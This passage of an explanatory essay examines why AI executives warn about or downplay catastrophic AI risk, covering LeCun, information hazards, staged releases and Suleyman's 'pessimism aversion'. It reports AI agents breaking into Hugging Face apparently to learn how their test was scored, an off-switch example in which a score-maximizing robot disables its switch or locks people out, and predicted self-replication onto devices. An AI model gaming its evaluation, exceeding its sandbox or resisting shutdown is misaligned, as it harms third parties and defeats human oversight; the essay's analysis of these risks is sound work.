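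LeCun concludes that the warnings do harm and no good. He told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and run "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" for the industry. He also accuses rival executives of using fear to lobby. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) noted that LeCun worries more about large companies bending regulation to their advantage than about extinction. He also offers a psychological explanation, blaming "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has devoted much attention to AI risk, and calling Amodei "deluded". If he is right about the technology, this might explain why intelligent people believe the warnings, but it can't show that the warnings are false.

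### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

LeCun's third step is largely right. Very intelligent people are often uninterested in power, and being good at chemistry doesn't make anyone want to rule. But the arguments of his best-known critics don't depend on machines wanting to rule. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, argues that an AI able to set its own subgoals will discover that more control helps with almost any task. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need to value its own existence to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

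Suppose the robot scores 1 for bringing the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it first disables the switch, after subtracting 0.01 for the effort. A robot that only maximizes its score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no ambition or resentment.

LeCun's guardrails are a serious answer to this. His proposed systems would predict the results of possible actions and choose a plan that meets the objective without breaking a guardrail. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.09 for touching the switch would make the robot leave it alone. This approach could be considerably more reliable than training a language model to behave well and hoping it does so in unfamiliar situations, because the system would have to check every plan against the same limits.

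But the designers have to think of the right limits. The robot could leave the switch alone and lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach it. If they added a penalty for locking doors, the robot might find another way to keep people from the switch. They could instead forbid anything that makes it harder for people to stop the robot, which is closer to what they want but much harder to define. The system also needs accurate predictions, since a guardrail can't block a harm that the system doesn't predict.

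LeCun and his critics mainly disagree about whether these problems can be solved. His critics haven't shown that every capable AI will seek power, since a system with a limited task, little time and good constraints may have no use for it, and LeCun hasn't shown that engineers can write guardrails that hold against a planner more capable than they are. His observation about evolution doesn't settle the question either. Forlini reported in October that Anthropic thought AI models might start to replicate themselves "within months", most likely on devices such as smart ovens and televisions. If that happened and the copies varied, those best at spreading and avoiding removal would become the most common, through a process similar to the one LeCun blames for the human urge to dominate.

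### Jet engines and leaky sandboxes

LeCun compares AI with jet engines to answer people who demand a solution before the technology exists. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one, but engineers later made them reliable enough to carry passengers across oceans. He is right that much of the knowledge must come from building and testing. The French account of his views includes a similar argument about aircraft, which people built, crashed and improved.

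That method worked because each crash killed a limited number of people and everyone else could learn from it. Airlines also don't fly passengers with a new engine until the manufacturer has tested it at length and a regulator has approved it. Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 pause letter, which asked for safety work to come first. LeCun can reply that human-level AI is far enough away for that work to happen without a pause, but then the comparison with aviation depends on his forecast.

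Another difference became easier to see in the summer of 2026. METR thought the agents that broke into Hugging Face were probably trying to find out how their test was scored, which an engine on a test stand doesn't do.

LeCun told Forlini that the incident gave him "zero concerns". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view and held OpenAI's management responsible.

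LeCun has a good case on the sandboxes, since better isolation might well have prevented the attack. But his word "exactly" goes too far, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. His explanation also supports his critics' argument. If the agents broke into another company simply because that was useful for a task, they did what Hinton and Russell say a machine can do without any wish to dominate.

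A preventable accident is not necessarily reassuring, either. LeCun says that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini reported that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". Anyone who shares LeCun's calm has to believe that the laboratories will become competent at containing their models before the models become much better at escaping.

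The incident provides little evidence about whether language models can reach human-level intelligence. Other events of 2026 are more relevant. For example, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, which makes it harder to describe these systems as superficial generators of text. LeCun can answer that proving geometry results is different from understanding a physical setting such as a kitchen, and that OpenAI did more than enlarge a language model. But attackers don't need a machine with that kind of understanding to damage a power grid, so the first step of his argument gives little reassurance about catastrophes short of extinction.

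If LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, succeeds in giving AI the abilities he says language models lack, their absence will no longer be a reason not to worry, and his case will depend on the guardrails.

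## Withholding detail to prevent misuse or panic

Zuckerberg and LeCun object to warnings of catastrophe because they think the warnings are mistaken or do harm. An executive who believes the warnings might still say less, either because the details could help somebody cause a disaster or because the public could panic. These two reasons rest on different evidence and justify withholding different things.

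### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, an executive who withholds a warning as an information hazard implies that the warning is correct.

Bostrom listed more than 30 kinds of hazard, of which five are relevant here:

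- **Data hazard:** specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon, create a risk.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea creates a risk even without the details. Sometimes the mere demonstration that something is possible encourages others to try it.
- **Attention hazard:** pointing to a particularly potent idea creates a risk even if the idea is already public.
- **Evocation hazard:** a vivid presentation triggers a harmful state of mind that a dry account of the same facts would not.
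- **Psychological reaction hazard:** the information makes the person who receives it sad or otherwise worse off.

Drawing attention to public information can help an attacker choose among many possible plans. This risk, called an attention hazard, is easy to underestimate because anyone can already look the information up. If 50 plans look equally promising and only one would work, an attacker who tries them in random order will need 25.5 attempts on average. If a well-informed person publicly narrows the list to two, the average falls to 1.5.

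Bostrom also gave reasons to be suspicious of secrecy. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to its value, and policies that restrict information have often served special interests. He did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so his categories alone can't justify keeping anything secret.

### Four things an executive could disclose

An executive could disclose at least four kinds of detail about a catastrophic risk, and they differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. People often talk about them as if they were all equally sensitive.

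| Disclosure | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|
| A method of causing harm | Instructions, or at least some of the missing steps |
| The existence of a dangerous capability | A reason to try, and perhaps a hint about which tool to use |
| An estimate of how likely a catastrophe is | Almost nothing, since the work is the same whether the figure is 2% or 20% |
| The date by which the danger is expected | Very little, beyond a hint about when to try again |

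The misuse argument clearly justifies withholding only the methods for causing harm. It also justifies withholding the fact that a model has a dangerous capability when that news would surprise a capable attacker, just as the first atomic bomb showed every government that such a bomb would work. The argument is much weaker when the model is already on sale, because attackers can then discover the capability themselves. An executive who won't give a probability or a date needs another reason, such as Hassabis's view that nobody knows enough to put a number on the danger.

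It can be hard for a company to share evidence that a model is dangerous without also revealing how to misuse it. Outsiders who doubt the danger will want to see how the company tested the model, and a full record of the test may contain steps that the company wants to keep from attackers. Three cases show how companies have dealt with this problem.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model, its training data or its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of the seven authors, so he was involved in all three cases.

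OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure this was the right one. The announcement discusses misuse and publication norms and doesn't mention a sudden breakthrough. This supports Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the announcement, in his later dispute with OpenAI over why the company had been cautious.

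In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a forerunner of iterative deployment. It would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. By its six-month review in August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Some other developers had also chosen to withhold their own large models. The review also cited a study of GPT-2 news articles that a person had selected, as a propagandist would. In one group of readers, 72% found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times.

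OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after withholding it for nine months, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but nobody had caught them doing it. OpenAI also published a tool that detected about 95% of the full model's text, and acknowledged that publishing it would help some people evade detection.

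The lack of misuse may mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second seems more likely, because several groups already had equivalent models and anyone had been able to download a version half the size since August. But some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI said it couldn't be aware of every threat and spammers have no reason to disclose which software they use.

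The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to how it had done so and to the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up". This was a better complaint than that the feared harm never came. Withholding the model also attracted attention to it. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that urged the company to publish the model, described a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". If OpenAI had quietly published only the small model, fewer people would have learned that a larger one might be useful for propaganda. But OpenAI would have given up the public discussion that was one of its reasons for withholding the larger one.

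### Biological risk in the Senate

The second case involves a much graver danger and much less published evidence. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether language models could help people misuse biology. He gave the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered interested senators a fuller private briefing.

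He said in general terms that some steps towards a biological weapon require expertise that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. AI systems in 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them unless developers put safeguards in place. Anthropic had already trained its model to be less likely to answer harmful requests, and had built systems to identify people who made them.

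Amodei withheld the method, outlined the capability, gave a date, and put the probability into words instead of a number. This is close to what the misuse argument supports. Preventing misuse is the obvious explanation for leaving out the detail, but this is an inference because he did not give a reason.

Amodei could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone build a weapon. If the study compared people using the model with people using only a search engine, he could have reported how many of the difficult steps each group completed. Those figures would have shown the senators how much difference the model made, and they would have contained no instructions. Without them, nobody outside the briefings could judge whether the "straightforward extrapolation" was reasonable. Amodei said that the officials and researchers he had briefed all found the results disquieting, which is some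 evidence that the study was serious, but the public had to take his word for their reaction too.

Giving a date at least made part of the claim testable. The two to three years ended in July 2026. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that had already appeared, so he still saw them as mostly ahead. This suggests that the danger arrived no sooner than the late end of his range. It doesn't refute the forecast, because he had predicted what AI could do without safeguards, and Anthropic and others had added some.

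### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

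Anthropic's first reason was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company also expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to reach the same level before long. It wanted to give defenders a head start, and it wanted time to develop safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

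A head start is more useful here than it was with GPT-2, because the defenders had a list of flaws to fix, whereas the public was supposed to use the GPT-2 delay to become more sceptical of what it read online, which had no specific tasks to complete. In an invented example, if there are 1,000 serious flaws, defenders fix 100 a month, and rivals need six months to catch up, attackers will find 400 flaws instead of 1,000. The real benefit depends on whether people install the fixes.

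Anthropic also found a good way to give evidence of software flaws without revealing how to exploit the unrepaired ones. It published technical details only for flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the string, but changing even one letter would produce a different string. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. Until then, the hash shows only that some text exists, not that it describes a real flaw.

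The announcement still created an idea hazard, because any attacker could learn from it that an AI model could do this. Anthropic evidently thought attackers would find out soon anyway. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, considered the security risks credible and the restriction a reasonable trade-off. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), however, cited sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, withholding Mythos Preview would protect people much less once attackers could use GPT-5.5. Some critics also suspected that the restriction was partly marketing, a charge that companies face when they call their own products dangerous.

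Anthropic has since widened access. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, noted that Anthropic released the modestly stronger Claude Mythos 5 in June. In October Anthropic opened an expanded programme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work. Widening access over time suits software, where a detail becomes much less dangerous once people have installed the fix. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, and Amodei wrote in a footnote to his June essay that severe biological risks may be harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Some details from the 2023 study may therefore never be safe to publish, which strengthens the case for describing its design and results in other ways.

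In all three cases, the companies openly described capabilities but withheld methods. None gave a numerical probability of serious harm, although such a number would have helped legislators much more than attackers.

### Whether executives cite panic

Fear of panic would justify withholding much more than fear of misuse would, because predicting the probability or date of a catastrophe gives an attacker almost no help but could frighten the public.

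None of the three announcements gives panic as a reason for withholding anything. LeCun complains that other executives frighten people, but he isn't keeping quiet about a danger he believes in. An executive may stay silent because he secretly fears causing panic, but he may equally well think that the risk is small or that discussing it is someone else's job.

Amodei's June essay is perhaps the closest thing to a direct statement on withholding detail to prevent panic, though he concludes against it. He rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing". He wrote that people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real, that he has a duty to be transparent about them, and that public concern is democratic accountability at work. He feared that this concern could "descend into formless anger and violence", but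 he wanted to direct it towards constructive solutions rather than telling people less.

### What disaster research found

If executives did keep quiet to prevent panic, they would be assuming that the public is prone to panic, which disaster researchers have disputed for decades. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, defined panic narrowly as an acute fear in which people lose control of themselves and flee without regard for others. He thought it was most likely when people believed they were about to be trapped and felt powerless and alone. He and his colleagues rarely found it in the disasters they studied.

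Lee Clarke, another sociologist, reached the same conclusion in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). People in burning buildings and bombed cities are often terrified, but they usually keep following ordinary social rules and help those around them, including strangers. He pointed to the largely orderly evacuation of the World Trade Center in September 2001.

Clarke and Caron Chess then asked why people in authority keep expecting panic. *Elites and Panic* (2008) described three connections between elites and panic. Elites fear that the public will panic, they can cause panic by what they do or say, and they can panic themselves. The last of these has become known as elite panic, and it can do more damage than panic in a crowd because officials and executives control information, money and police.

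The idea of elite panic complicates the case for private briefings as the calm alternative to public warnings. The people Amodei briefed in 2023 found the results disquieting, and Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described how senators from both parties reacted to his public testimony. Alarm over Mythos also prompted the Trump administration's improvised restrictions in 2026. Alarm isn't panic, and the restrictions may have been sensible, but briefing people privately only limits who might overreact.

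It is less clear how much of this research applies to AI. A fire is visible, close and over within hours, and people know how to respond, whereas catastrophic risk from AI is uncertain and may develop over years without most people noticing. Quarantelli's definition of panic hardly applies, because there is no exit to run to. The finding that people rarely stampede therefore can't show that they would stay calm or make good decisions after years of warnings.

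The finding about elites probably does apply to AI executives. If officials have repeatedly overestimated how badly the public would react to sudden danger, executives should be wary of their own intuitions about how it would react to a danger that develops more slowly. They also have more opportunity to check those intuitions. A fire chief has to decide within minutes what to tell a crowd, but an AI company can test a warning on a few hundred people before publishing it.

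### Harm without panic

Someone who defends withholding detail can accept everything the disaster researchers say, because alarm can do harm even if nobody panics. If an executive announced that AI could soon break into banks, each customer might sensibly withdraw some money, and together those withdrawals could cause a sound bank to fail.

Fatalism is a less obvious danger. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is certain has no reason to support a safety law, which is roughly why Amodei calls such a belief self-fulfilling. But people become fatalistic when they think nothing will help, and they can think the danger is large without thinking that. If a disaster would harm a voter 1,000 times as much as a law would burden them, supporting the law is worthwhile as long as they think it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. An executive who worries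 about fatalism should therefore spend more time explaining what would reduce the danger, and has little reason to hide how big it is.

Alarm can also lead to hasty policy. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic knew AI might one day threaten millions of people, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He thought there was a high risk that early laws would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers. Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules had the same problem, he wrote, because following a fixed list of requirements could easily mean spending 95% of the effort on things that turned out to matter very little. People can also direct their alarm at the wrong target. Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI.

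These are better reasons for caution than the risk of panic, but they mostly favour giving people more information. Legislators who hear only that AI could help someone build a biological weapon have to guess which models to regulate and how. If they also know roughly how much a model helps, how testers measured it and when the danger is likely to become serious, they can write a narrower law. Bostrom wrote that sometimes "the danger lies in partial information", and that the best response may then be to provide more information.

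## Suleyman: technologists avoid the subject because it is unpleasant

Mustafa Suleyman believes that many people in technology say little about catastrophe because they would rather not think about it. He and Bhaskar called this habit "pessimism aversion" in *The Coming Wave*, their 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology.

The glossary of *The Coming Wave* defines pessimism aversion as the tendency of people, particularly elites, to "ignore, downplay, or reject narratives they see as overly negative". It treats this as a variant of optimism bias, which means expecting better outcomes than the evidence suggests. The first chapter also describes a "pessimism-aversion trap", in which fear of dark possibilities leads people to analyse them badly and ignore them.

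By the glossary's definition, anyone who rejects a forecast as exaggerated is averse to pessimism, even if they are right. The chapter adds that the cause is fear and that the analysis is wrong. Anyone who applies the term to a particular executive should therefore have evidence of both the fear and the error.

### The boardroom and the seminar

Suleyman illustrates the trap with two meetings. At the first, a few years after he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he gave a presentation to about a dozen influential founders, chief executives and technologists on the American West Coast. He warned that AI might invade privacy, spread misinformation, produce new cyberweapons and, over a few decades, put large numbers of people out of work. His last slide showed the townspeople of *The Simpsons* marching with clubs and torches. His listeners stared blankly, then replied that economic indicators showed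 no sign of this, that AI would create new demand and new jobs, and that people had always found solutions.

The second was a university seminar on technology risks shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor explained that machines for making DNA now cost only tens of thousands of dollars, and that a single person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The participants squirmed, then said there must be controls, or such diseases must be hard to make. Suleyman was shaken but said nothing. At dinner everyone chatted as usual, and he writes, "I joined in." He later admits he was stuck in the trap for too long.

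Suleyman is the only source for both stories, and the first is a poor example of avoidance. His listeners gave reasons, some of them respectable, and much of what he warned about was not catastrophic. The seminar is a more convincing example, though the professor's subject was synthetic biology rather than AI. The participants could have looked into whether controls existed, but Suleyman says they went to dinner instead.

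### How a group falls silent

Suleyman says people put frightening conclusions aside with a vague hope that something will turn up. They find the conclusions painful to think about, or awkward to raise because colleagues may accuse them of catastrophizing. When enough people do this, the group starts to treat silence as good judgment. He calls this attitude the default in technology and policy circles.

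A group can reach that point even if half its members are worried. Suppose 12 people are at a table and six are privately alarmed, but each of the six will speak only after another listener does. Nobody speaks, so each of them sees 11 apparently calm colleagues. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If one person spoke first, all six could start talking. This is a reason for executives to voice their worries even when they have nothing new to report.

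Suleyman's own history fits this social part of the explanation better than the emotional part. In the same chapter he writes that he had made his argument about the dangers many times over the previous decade "behind closed doors". He may have looked away after the seminar, but for much of that decade he was evidently able to discuss the subject and chose to do so in private. He says he went public because the technology's effects had become harder to ignore.

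### What investors do with bad news

Psychologists and economists have studied the emotional part under the name of information avoidance. *Information Avoidance*, by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, reviews research showing that people sometimes avoid information even when it is useful and free. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) describes a well-known example, in which people avoid information that they fear will cause them psychological discomfort. In both its Scandinavian and American datasets, investors logged in to look at their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling.

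The paper also proposes a model of why people might do this. An investor already knows how the market has done, and can check her own portfolio now or find out later. Checking makes the news feel stronger by a factor of 1 + *α*. Waiting avoids this, but she adjusts her expectations more slowly, so a share *θ* of the feeling returns later. If the market news is worth *p* to her, and we leave out her attitude to uncertainty, checking now is better than waiting by (*α* − *θ*) × *p*.

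Suppose, with made-up values, that *α* is 0.5 and *θ* is 0.2. A loss of 10 then feels like 15 if she checks and 12 in total if she waits, so she waits. A gain of 10 is worth 15 if she checks and 12 if she waits, so she checks. Someone whose *θ* was larger than *α* would do the opposite. People do seem to vary. In *The Ostrich Effect*, a later study of daily account activity at a large asset manager, Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues sorted investors into "ostriches" and "anti-ostriches".

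In the model, information can also be useful. The investor in the example would check after a loss if knowing the result were worth more than 3 to her. This is a problem for Suleyman, who thinks pessimism aversion tends to come from people in secure and powerful positions. A chief executive has more reason to look at bad news about AI than a junior engineer does, because the chief executive can delay a model and the engineer can do little. Suleyman could reply that such news also hurts the chief executive more. Karlsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people feel bad outcomes more strongly when they feel responsible for them.

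Investors are an imperfect parallel in other ways:

- A portfolio has a definite value that anyone with the password can see. No executive can log in and read off the probability of an AI catastrophe, so someone who rejects a warning may be rejecting an argument rather than a fact.
- The study measured whether people looked for information. The seminar participants had already listened to a day of bad news, and what they did was refuse to believe it.
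- Investors check their accounts alone, so their logins can't show how a group comes to treat silence as wisdom.

Karlsson and colleagues suggested that the effect might also lead a business executive to put off investigating a deal with warning signs. That is much closer to the situation of someone running an AI laboratory, but they tested the idea only on investors.

### Fear or incentives

In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with current and former staff of AI laboratories on frominside.ai. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the staff said laboratories celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution.

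If they are right, people could keep quiet without being afraid of the subject. An engineer might be comfortable thinking about extinction but say nothing about it after noticing that the company mostly praises builders. Builders will tend to get more praise even where the leaders take the danger seriously, because people can see a successful launch but not an accident that a cautious colleague prevented.

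The difference matters because it changes the remedy. Someone who finds the subject unbearable might cope better if given a specific task that reduces the danger, whereas someone who fears for their career needs the company to reward caution.

Some of the evidence from September favours incentives over fear as the reason technologists avoid the subject. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, The Washington Times (2026) reported. If so, they have faced the thought and are avoiding the consequences of saying it in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, told Reuters that many former colleagues had shared their concerns with him privately since the Hugging Face attack.

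Other staff describe their leaders differently. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) summarized an Axios investigation in which at least 24 sources spoke about the dangers of unreleased models. Some said executives were out of touch with the scale of the risks. The two accounts may be about different executives. Executives could also be out of touch because bad news doesn't always reach them, rather than because they are afraid. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the company had become more siloed before she left in 2024, and that it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology. People may stop raising concerns because doing so achieves nothing.

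The interviews can't show how common any of this is. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report from SMARTmania, noted that Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed, had found people through its own contacts, and had overrepresented safety staff in the sample relative to their share of the workforce. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. People who agree to discuss extinction on camera are not avoiding the subject, so they can only report what they have noticed about quieter colleagues.

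SMARTmania compared the interviews with a broader AI Impacts survey from December 2024, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss was 10%. About nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply. The nonrespondents would include anyone who avoids the subject, but also many people who were just busy.

### When the diagnosis replaces an argument

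Suleyman expects readers to object that change will be gradual, that institutions are robust, and that past prophets of doom were wrong. He then describes pessimism aversion as "an ingrained gut refusal" to accept that seriously destabilizing outcomes are possible. A reader with good reasons for doubt could fairly feel that he has attributed their doubt to psychology instead of answering their objections. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, he invites refutation and says he would love to be wrong, and the rest of the book argues his case at length.

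Some people have considered Suleyman's argument and still disagree. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly discussed pessimism aversion and praised the book's research, but still found the book "overly alarmist". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the extinction scenario a story that the AI industry has imposed. Ball can hardly be avoiding the topic after publishing an article about it. The same goes for LeCun, who gives technical reasons for his lack of concern whenever he is asked.

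In their review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs interpret pessimism aversion as motivated reasoning, or believing what one wants to believe. Motivated reasoning can also lead people toward pessimism, because a person who has built a reputation on warnings has a reason to find new dangers convincing.

Pessimism aversion doesn't explain the people who warn publicly about AI and keep working on it, either. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's claim that staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, while still working there. Qureshi introduces an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent time among AI researchers, by noting that some of them think their technology might kill everyone but are building it anyway.

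Suleyman has a partial answer, since he also accuses people of being in the trap when they "nod along without actually taking any action". But if both silence and agreement can be signs of the trap, his theory is very hard to disprove. Kokotajlo's explanation is more useful. He says senior people at the laboratories have "convinced themselves that they are the good guys" and that things would be worse if they stopped alone. They may see the danger clearly but avoid a different unpleasant thought, that they ought to stop. Or they may be right about their rivals. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks they are wrong and that the companies "could just stop unilaterally".

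### Telling avoidance from disagreement

Several explanations often fit the same public statement, so the best evidence would come from how people behave in private and what they do with new information.

| Reason for saying little | In private conversation | When a new safety report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the subject | Avoids it there too | Puts off reading it if the news is likely to be bad |
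| Cost of speaking | Admits to being worried | Reads it, but says little publicly |
| Disagreement | Gives the same reasons as in public | Reads it or skips it, whatever it is likely to find |

A laboratory could test this much as the investor study did, by sending executives a one-line summary of every safety report and recording whether they click to read the rest. If they opened 60% of the reports with reassuring summaries but only 30% of those with worrying ones, that would look like an ostrich effect. Workload would be a poor explanation for that gap, because executives' jobs give them a reason to read the worrying reports first. Executives who thought the danger was small would probably open few reports of either kind.

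Without such records, outsiders have to guess. When OpenAI missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, perhaps somebody didn't want to look, but busy people also miss warnings they would have welcomed.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman has continued to discuss AI risk since joining Microsoft. The 2025 paperback of his book still contains his account of the trap, and he has since called for laboratories to share information about their models with third parties.

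In November he promised to call for a halt if AI began to become conscious. That goes further than his first chapter, where he doubted that companies or governments would accept a moratorium and warned that stopping new technology was itself dangerous. But the promise requires nothing of Microsoft as long as he sees no evidence of consciousness. In the chapter he was more concerned with engineered pandemics and enormous cyberattacks. It would be harder, and more informative, for him to say which test results on those dangers would make him stop work on a Microsoft model.

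By Suleyman's own standard, agreeing that there is a problem is not enough. He can fairly say that he never recommended abandoning the technology, and that building it carefully is a form of action. It is easier to check whether he has acted on his proposal to share information with third parties, because Microsoft could start with its own models before its rivals agreed.

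## Musk: the early warner who says he was ignored

Unlike Suleyman, who admits he kept quiet about a danger he had noticed, Elon Musk says he saw the danger of AI early and warned people in power. He says they ignored him, and that he then decided taking part was better than watching others build it.

Musk often refers to this account, which gives listeners who accept it a reason to take his warnings seriously and an explanation for why he builds AI himself. RIA Novosti (2026) reported that in September 2026, after endorsing Amodei's call for pacing, he replied "Twelve years ago" to his own 2014 post calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI* reports that he pointed instead to a 2023 post in which he rated AGI a "significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons". He may have pointed to both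 posts.

### Twelve years of warning and building

| Year | What Musk said or did about the danger | What he did to build AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Compared AI with nuclear weapons and, at MIT, with summoning a demon | |
| 2015 | Gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research | Co-founded OpenAI in December |
| 2017 | Asked US governors to regulate AI before a disaster | Negotiated for control of a planned for-profit OpenAI |
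| 2018 | Said in an interview that he had tried for years to get AI slowed down and regulated, and that nobody had listened | Left OpenAI's board and planned to develop AI at Tesla |
| 2023 | Signed the pause letter | Launched xAI |
| 2026 | Pointed back to his old warnings | Merged xAI with SpaceX |

The middle column supports Musk's claim that he warned early. His first warnings came eight years before ChatGPT, when he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote, so they are hard to dismiss as advertising. He also spent money on the problem.

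Musk warned early, but that doesn't make him right. His 2014 post gave no date, mechanism or probability, so events could not refute it, and the same is true of Hassabis's "non-zero". Musk was more specific in private. In February 2016 he wrote to OpenAI colleagues that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. DeepMind did not do so in that time, but this is weak evidence against a forecast that gave the event such low odds.

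The order of events in the table is a bigger problem for his account. Musk co-founded OpenAI before he spoke to the governors, and nearly three years before he said that nobody had listened. The failure of his appeals for regulation can't be why he started building AI, since he was still making those appeals afterward. The explanation fits xAI better, which came five years after the interview. But he had already told OpenAI's staff in 2018 that Tesla would compete with them for engineers, so he was planning to do more than watch during those years.

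### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which owned DeepMind. He described it under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said OpenAI exists because Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

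Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, placed the conversation in 2015 and described Page as predicting that AI would bring utopia. Someone who expects utopia may be mistaken about the risk, and better evidence might change his mind. But evidence that extinction is likely gives no reason for caution to a person who doesn't mind AI replacing humanity. Page may have held both views, but the second is much more alarming in someone who helps control a leading AI laboratory.

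Musk's testimony alone can't establish Page's exact words, since he was recalling an 11-year-old conversation with someone he later fell out with. He says Page never spoke to him again after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google to OpenAI. By that account, the lab was a cause of their falling-out as well as a result of their argument.

His fear of Google is much better documented. In May 2015 Altman emailed him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Both men wrote these emails years before the lawsuit that made them public, when they had no court case to prepare for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described pre-trial evidence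 that Musk and Altman had agreed to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook.

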